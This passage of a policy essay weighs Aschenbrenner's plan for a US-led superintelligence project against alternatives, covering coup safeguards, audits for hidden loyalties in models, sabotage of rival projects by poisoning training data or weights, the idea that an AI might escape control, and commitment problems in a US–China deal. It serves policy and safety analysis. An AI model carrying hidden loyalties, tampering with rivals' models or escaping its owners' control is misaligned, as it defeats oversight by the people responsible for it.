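The historical part of his reply is weaker, because the American constitution has never had to work without officers who could restrain a president. Officers can do that only while the president needs them. Aschenbrenner says the head of a lab would not need employees' cooperation for a coup, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. A president with a robotic army would likewise not need officers' cooperation, and Aschenbrenner's own case against the CCP depends on dictators no longer needing people.

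Courts and Congress would still exist, and Congress could refuse to fund the project. Those checks might be enough if the transition took ten years, but they might not be if the executive gained its new powers within months and judges had to rely on the executive's AI systems to enforce their rulings.

The alternatives to a government project include several regulated companies as well as a private lab. Forethought compares its plan for an international project with the regulated companies, and lists the concentration of power as a disadvantage of its plan. Competing companies can expose one another's abuses and keep any one group from having exclusive access to the best AI. But they also have more reason to cut corners on safety, and a small company is less able to keep out foreign spies. Someone more worried about a coup than about losing control of AI could reasonably prefer regulated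 companies, at least until the government had built better safeguards.

### Safeguards that have to come first

Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, and says the United States should not repeat the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which was hidden even from the vice president. He leaves most of the other checks undecided and complains that hardly anyone has worked on them.

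In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) offers a more detailed design without taking a position on whether the government should run such a project. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to stop the project from training a new model or giving an existing one more authority. Researchers who thought a system was dangerous could raise objections through a formal process that had to resolve them, and they could stay anonymous by having a representative speak for them. Internal auditors would check how the project managed its risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.

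Most of these measures deal with accidents and loss of control. Hastings-Woodhouse does ask for a plan for responding to an internal attempt to seize power, but a board chosen for its knowledge of AI might be poorly prepared to judge whether a president's order was constitutional. The board would also need lawyers, and members whom the president could not dismiss at will.

The most urgent safeguard is a rule about whom the AI obeys, because once an army depended on AI that obeyed one leader, nobody else could order a change. Developers would have to train systems for the army and the government to follow the law and refuse to help anyone seize power, and legislators would have to see and debate the instructions. A system that reliably refused could be a better check than a nervous officer. Forethought's draft treaty contains a similar rule, which forbids AI from being loyal to any single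 country or person.

Audits for secret loyalties also have to start before one generation of AI designs the next. Suppose a company, a congressional office and an ally each examined a model, and each had a 70 percent chance of finding a hidden loyalty. If their results were independent, at least one would find it about 97 percent of the time. If they all used the same test, three audits might be no better than one. More auditors would also mean more people who could leak the weights, so the project would have to accept some loss of security in exchange for protection against its own leaders. Congress and the courts would also need access to AI about as capable as the executive's, or they could not check what the executive told them.

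Another Forethought proposal would have the United States stop frontier development for a month once AI crossed an agreed threshold and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month might be enough to settle terms that governments had already discussed for years, but it would hardly be enough to work out new ones from scratch.

The allies might lose their bargaining power before the coalition negotiates its permanent terms. Forethought's proposed treaty is an interim arrangement, which members would replace within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. By then, the United States might no longer need Dutch chipmaking machines, British researchers or its allies' money.

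## Why would China wait for the deal, and why would it believe it?

Aschenbrenner wants to offer China a deal only when both governments can see that the United States and its allies will win. Until then, China would have a strong reason to stop the American project by sabotage or force. After that, the United States would have little reason to keep its promises, because China could no longer punish it for breaking them.

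His essay covers the terms in a couple of sentences. In his interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner filled them in:

- *Non-interference.* The United States would promise not to use superintelligence against China, and would let it run its own affairs.
- *Shared benefits.* China would get the peaceful uses of the technology, and eventually its own "slice of the galaxy".
- *A ratio of compute.* The two sides would agree on how much compute China could have relative to the coalition, and "opposing AIs" would enforce the limit.
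- *Limits on new weapons.* Neither side would race to build the weapons of mass destruction that superintelligence might make possible.

China would also accept the coalition's safety norms in a US-led world order. Aschenbrenner does not say what the ratio would be, who would check that the Americans were complying, or what China could do if they weren't. When Patel wondered whether China would get a credible promise, Aschenbrenner replied that AIs would help with enforcement, and the conversation moved on. He also leaves open whether non-interference would cover Taiwan, which Beijing regards as an internal matter and he describes as a free neighbouring nation.

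### The months before the offer

In Aschenbrenner's account, the most dangerous moment comes after the intelligence explosion but before the robot factories are built. The United States would have vastly superhuman AI, but only in a few hard-to-defend data centres. Chinese leaders would know that a decisive American lead was coming and that they could prevent it by destroying those data centres. He told Patel that the Chinese leaders "might get desperate".

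His answer is the threat of nuclear retaliation. He compares the data centres to West Berlin in the late 1950s and early 1960s, when Eisenhower and Kennedy threatened nuclear war to keep the Soviet Union out of the city. He hopes the coalition can avoid such a standoff by getting so far ahead that China gives up. But China could still destroy a data centre with a missile, however far behind its AI research was.

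The Berlin comparison is also too reassuring. A Soviet leader who backed down over Berlin lost nothing that the Soviet Union already held. If Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, a Chinese leader who backed down would leave China permanently at America's mercy. A threat would deter that leader much less, because doing nothing would look almost as bad as the punishment.

A nuclear threat is even less useful against sabotage that nobody can trace. Aschenbrenner concedes that China might be able to destroy a data centre without being identified. When Patel mentioned Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, Aschenbrenner replied that the United States needed to be working on a Stuxnet to use against the Chinese project. Such an attack might lengthen the American lead, but it would also give China a reason to doubt the promise of non-interference that the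 United States would make soon afterwards.

China could attack the supply of chips instead. Patel asked why it wouldn't invade Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made. Aschenbrenner pointed out that someone could disable the chipmaking machines remotely, so an invader might not get to use them. That would be a good reason not to invade if China wanted the chips for itself, but broken machines would serve almost as well if it only wanted to keep the chips from the United States. Aschenbrenner also noted that Taiwan experts already considered the late 2020s the period of greatest danger, because China's military would be ready while the US Navy was at a low point.

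### Sabotage as deterrence

In March 2025 an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and the head of the data company Scale AI proposed a strategy built around this danger. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence, arguing that satellites could easily find its main site and that China would not wait for American dictates. They expect that if any country tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage its project. They call this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction" and think it already exists. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower could attack the other without ensuring its own ruin.

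A rival would start with espionage. It could then use hackers or insiders to tamper with the training data or the model's weights, and the victim might mistake the damage for an ordinary fault, since training results are hard to predict. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants would come next, then missile strikes and, in the worst case, threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying a data centre would offer some protection from missiles, but construction could take three to five times as long, and hackers and disloyal employees could still sabotage it.

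Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to preserve this mutual vulnerability. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences so that each could still retaliate against the other. Under the proposal, governments would build data centres far from cities, tell each other which projects they would attack, and allow inspections so that ordinary AI services were not attacked. Once relations improved, they could let AI slowly improve itself under joint supervision and negotiate how to share the benefits.

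This would have much the same result as Aschenbrenner's deal, with both countries sharing the benefits of superintelligence. But China would negotiate its share while it could still sabotage the American project, whereas Aschenbrenner's offer would come after China had lost that power.

The two plans also differ on security. Aschenbrenner wants American labs to keep Chinese spies out. But if the labs succeeded, China could no longer keep up by stealing, which is its easiest option, and would be left with more violent ones. Katzke and Futerman describe this dilemma.

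### Would sabotage work?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence reliable. They think sabotage of AI projects doesn't meet four of them and may not meet the other three.

| Condition | Nuclear weapons | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| There is a clear line that triggers a response | A missile launch | No: AI improves gradually, and no single step obviously justifies an attack |
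| The threat is visible | Radar and satellites detect missiles | No: a project could be hidden, and outsiders could misjudge what its AI can do |
| The victim knows who attacked | Usually | No: AI could imitate another country's methods |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Very likely | Unclear |
| Retaliation succeeds | Very likely | Unclear: the target could rebuild or train its model elsewhere |
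| The weapons stay under their owner's control | Very likely | Unclear: an advanced AI might escape |
| Both sides understand the situation | Yes | Not yet |

They add that the United States could deter the saboteurs. In its 2018 nuclear strategy, the first Trump administration suggested that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, makes the more practical objection that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

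The lack of a clear line is probably the least serious of these problems. In a reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article, someone who apparently helped write the strategy proposes drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help. The reply's author argues that such an effort would probably last for months, and that a rival could detect and disrupt it. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that a vague threat can also deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably take more risks if it knew that nobody would shoot.

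The objections weaken the case for a stable stalemate more than the case for fearing sabotage. The stalemate Hendrycks and colleagues describe requires both governments to be confident that an attack would work, so that neither starts a dangerous project. Beijing could decide to attack with much less confidence than that, and the attack might not need to do lasting damage. If China were six months behind and kept working, an attack that delayed the Americans by six months would close the gap.

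Delaney puts rough numbers on the argument:

- There is a 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months.
- If it does, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down.

Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The same numbers imply a 17 percent chance that China will carry out serious attacks and the United States will continue anyway, which is the most likely route to a war. These are one researcher's guesses, but even if the 17 percent figure were several times too high, the risk would be large for a plan meant to end in a peaceful settlement.

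### Would China go to war?

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from gaining an advantage it does not yet have. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines what would make governments more or less likely to launch one over AGI. Experts disagree widely about how likely such an attack is. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) puts Burdette and Demelash at the low end of the range and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

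The case for a low estimate is that China's leaders would have to believe several uncertain things at once: that superintelligence was real and close, that an attack would stop it, and that they could survive the American response. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless computing, and they think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it.

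History partly supports this view. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. As Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the philosopher Bertrand Russell once proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, even though the Soviet Union and China at first had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

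The Cuban missile crisis suggests that China might not wait. In 1962 Kennedy risked nuclear war over missiles that made the United States more vulnerable but did not threaten to disarm it. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner's plan makes that visibility hard to avoid, because China has to see that the United States is winning before it will accept that it has lost.

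### Why a good offer might not be enough

Even if China waited and the United States made a generous offer, China would face a commitment problem, which arises when a promise is hard to believe because the side making it will later have both the power and a motive to break it. The political scientist James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) how this problem can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid.

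War destroys lives and wealth, so there should usually be a peaceful bargain that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose the United States and China are dividing something worth 100. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning all of it, and each would suffer damage worth 20. Fighting is therefore worth 50 − 20, or 30, to each, and both would prefer any split that gave each more than 30.

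Now suppose the United States will have a decisive advantage next year and could then take everything with almost no losses. It promises China 40 next year if China doesn't attack. Both would gain, since China would get 40 instead of 30 and the United States would get 60 instead of 30. But next year the United States could keep its promise and have 60, or break it and have 100. If China's leaders expect it to break the promise, they will fight now.

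Neither side has misunderstood anything in this example. China doesn't even have to fear an invasion, because, as Fearon points out, a declining country may attack out of fear of the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger. Concessions today can make up for a small loss of power, but probably not for the permanent loss that Aschenbrenner describes.

China should wait only if it is confident enough that the United States will keep its word. The table shows how confident China has to be, assuming a broken promise would leave it with nothing.

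| American promise | War would cost China 20 | War would cost China 40 | War would cost China 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75% | 25% | Wait regardless |
| 80 | 38% | 13% | Wait regardless |

The last column gives the best argument that China would wait. If war would be worse than domination, China should not attack even if it is sure that the Americans are lying. A nuclear war might well be that bad. But party leaders who expected to lose power, and perhaps their lives, might disagree, and covert sabotage would harm China far less than war. A bigger offer also helps less than the table suggests, because the United States would gain 80 instead of 40 by breaking its promise.

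Patell and Guest note, more hopefully, that China may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to threaten China's survival. If China gives each of these an independent 50 percent chance, the chance that all three are true is only 12.5 percent. Suppose China keeps half of the 100 unless the United States overpowers it. Waiting is then worth about 44, while a war in which it loses 20 is still worth only 30, so China should wait.

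Aschenbrenner's timing removes most of that doubt. By the time it was clear who would win, China would know that a decisive advantage was possible and that the United States was about to have one. It would be unsure only about American intentions. If it thought there was an even chance that they were good, waiting would be worth 25, and it should attack if it still could.

### Reasons to doubt the promise

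Patell and Guest give two reasons why a government's good behaviour today is weak evidence of how it would behave after victory. A government with a decisive advantage would no longer face the pressures that restrain it now, and its aims could change, either because voters chose a new president or because power changed the current one. The first kind of change is also a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument for error correction, because an election can reverse a promise to China as easily as it can reverse a mistake.

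Past deals would not reassure Beijing either. Even Britain, a close ally, kept its veto under the Quebec Agreement for less than five years. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea has cited Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons. Chinese officials can also read what Americans write about superintelligence, including Amodei's hope for an "eternal 1991". Wildeford and Delaney say that the United States may not want to give up the chance to make the world order more liberal and democratic.

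The United States might keep its word anyway. Delaney points out that even if it could defeat China, a conflict would divert resources from an economy growing at extraordinary speed and end a profitable trade. American cities would also still be at risk if a few Chinese warheads survived.

The promise would therefore be easiest to believe if the American advantage were not quite decisive, because China could then still punish a breach. But the United States would also have less power to impose the deal, and would have to offer terms that China liked.

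### Binding the winner

Making a sacrifice to show goodwill would not solve the problem. In the example above, an honest American government would get 60 from the deal and 30 from war, so it would give up as much as 30 to reassure China. A dishonest one would get 100 by breaking the deal later, so it would give up as much as 70. China would learn nothing from a sacrifice of 20, because both kinds of government would make it. Patell and Guest reach the same conclusion in a formal model. To change what the United States does after it wins, a penalty has to fall only on a government that breaks its promise, and it has to be larger than the government's gain from breaking it, which is 40 in the example.

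Damage to its reputation would probably not be enough to deter America from breaking the deal. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other countries would have little leverage over a state that no longer needed them.

Aschenbrenner relies on AI systems to enforce the deal. If each side used its own AI to inspect the other, the arrangement would favour the winner, because America's AI would be more capable than the Chinese systems it inspected, while China's would be less capable than the American ones. Inspections could enforce China's compute limit quite well but might easily miss an American violation.

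The United States could instead train its own AI to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that it refused to help overthrow their governments. Patell and Guest describe several obstacles:

- Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply undo the training.
- China would have to verify that the known models had this safeguard and that there were no secret models without it.
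- A model that refused to plan an attack might still do ordinary research that led to new weapons.
- The model might help to build a successor that lacked the safeguard.

Developers could deal with the last problem by training each model to help build only successors that have the same safeguard. But that would make the safeguard very hard for anyone to change, and safety researchers want to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong.

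Sharing control of compute would give China something more tangible. Aschenbrenner's ratio would limit China's chips, and it would protect China only if it limited American ones too. Patell and Guest suggest the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control. American companies would use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its promise. According to the partial count from 2025, the United States had nearly eight times as much compute as China, so it would have to keep about seven-eighths of its chips abroad for their loss to bring it down to China's level. No American government is likely to agree to that, and one with a decisive advantage might take the chips back by force. The host could make this harder by destroying them at the first sign of an attack on China.

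Hendrycks and colleagues mention a related idea, joint off-switches, which would let each side shut down dangerous AI projects. Patell and Guest also consider penalties that take effect automatically. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a somewhat similar mechanism. If one party reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. In the AI version, a switch might cut the power to American military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. Washington would reasonably fear that an enemy could fake the signal.

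Patell and Guest call these last mechanisms speculative and say that the United States seems very unlikely to accept them today. They think that several weaker measures together might be enough, as long as China was not certain that it faced disaster. If China expected to catch up eventually, it might need protection only until then.

### Making the offer earlier

These safeguards would be easier to set up before anyone had won. China could inspect American AI while its own experts still understood it, and refuse to go ahead if the switches didn't work. It could also insist on terms that kept its nuclear deterrent intact, such as limits on missile defences and on tracking its submarines. The two countries could exchange concessions in small steps, so that neither would gain much by quitting at any point. Delaney finds it hard to imagine any promise made before victory that would bind the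 United States afterwards, which is a reason to preserve China's power to retaliate instead of relying on promises.

An early offer would be risky for the United States, because China might accept the benefits and keep racing. Aschenbrenner expects agreements between close rivals to collapse because either side can cheat, and the two governments have not begun to negotiate the inspections that might prevent this. Under his plan, the United States would wait until it had clearly won before making a deal, so it would no longer have to trust China. But China would then find it even harder to trust the United States, because it would have no protection if the United States broke the deal.

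### The nuclear precedent

Aschenbrenner supports his plan with the history of nuclear weapons. He calls American leadership, followed by an exchange of civilian technology for limits on weapons, "the only path that's been shown to work". But America's main rivals built their own bombs before they had agreed to any such exchange. The Soviet Union tested its first in 1949 and China in 1964, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968.

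| Date | Event | Countries that had tested a nuclear weapon |
|---|---|---|
| July 1945 | First American test | United States |
| June 1946 | The United States presents the Baruch Plan | United States |
| August 1949 | First Soviet test | United States, Soviet Union |
| December 1953 | Eisenhower announces Atoms for Peace | The same two and Britain |
| July 1968 | Countries begin signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty | The same three, France and China |

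The Baruch Plan is the closest parallel to Aschenbrenner's deal, because the United States proposed it while it was the only country with the bomb. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work and inspected every country, and no government could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. It rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later.

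Soviet leaders had other reasons to refuse, including their dislike of foreign inspectors. But the plan had a commitment problem much like the one in Aschenbrenner's deal. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme and then trust the United States to disarm. It caught up instead of attacking or accepting the plan. Aschenbrenner leaves out this option when he says that China's only choice will be to negotiate. He could reply that nobody could catch up with a superintelligent rival, but then the American monopoly on the bomb is a poor precedent for what he has in mind.

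The United States had lost its nuclear monopoly more than four years before Atoms for Peace. The Soviet Union became a founding member of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. In August 1967 the two superpowers submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, almost 18 years after the first Soviet test. Both had large arsenals, which the treaty let them keep. China first tested a bomb in 1964 and joined the treaty only in 1992, as one of the five recognised nuclear powers.

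The history supports part of Aschenbrenner's claim. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and only nine have them today. This is largely because the United States shared technology, applied pressure and promised to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany. A similar mix might persuade smaller countries not to build superintelligence, but the coalition would have to be careful about what it shared. Canada supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful use, and India used it to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974.

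The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb, which is also some evidence of American restraint. But the bomb was not yet a decisive advantage. The United States had only about a dozen in 1947, and the Soviet army could have threatened Western Europe in response to an attack.

American leadership helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons but did not persuade America's main rival to give them up. The Soviet Union agreed to restrain other countries after it had become too strong for the United States to disarm. Under a comparable agreement on AI, China would keep enough power to defend itself and would work with the United States to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.
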